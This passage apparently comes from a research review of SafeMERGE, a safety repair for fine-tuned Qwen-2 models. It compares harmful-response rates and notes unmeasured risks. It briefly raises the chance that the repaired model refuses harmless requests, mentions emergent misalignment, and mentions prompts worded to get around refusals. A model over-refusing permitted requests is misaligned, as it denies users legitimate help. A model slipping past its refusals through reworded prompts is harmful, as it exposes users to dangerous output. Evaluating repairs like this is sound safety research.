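SafeMERGE's results show that a low harmful-response rate can come from new behaviour rather than a return to the original model's behaviour. The original Qwen-2 model gave harmful responses to 18.2 per cent of DirectHarm requests, and the repaired mathematics model to 8.2 per cent. The repair had added safety training that the original never had. The lower rate may be welcome, but the repaired model could also refuse harmless requests that the original answered. Djuhera and colleagues do not report how often the model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, so we cannot tell from their results whether this happened.

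Even if the original and repaired models answer harmful requests at the same rate, they may answer different ones. If each answers 20 of 400, these could be the same 20 or two sets of 20 with none in common. Comparing the models request by request would show how much the sets overlap, and it would take little extra work because both models have to answer the test anyway.

Refusal tests may not detect some kinds of damage, such as emergent misalignment or the loss of judgement that Choudhary and colleagues found, so a repair judged only on refusals could leave these problems in place. Djuhera and colleagues also did not test requests worded to get around refusals.

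Switching off a LoRA adapter is still the only certain way to restore the model's original behaviour. A service can do this for every request that does not need the new skill, but it has to test the adapted model's safety for the rest.
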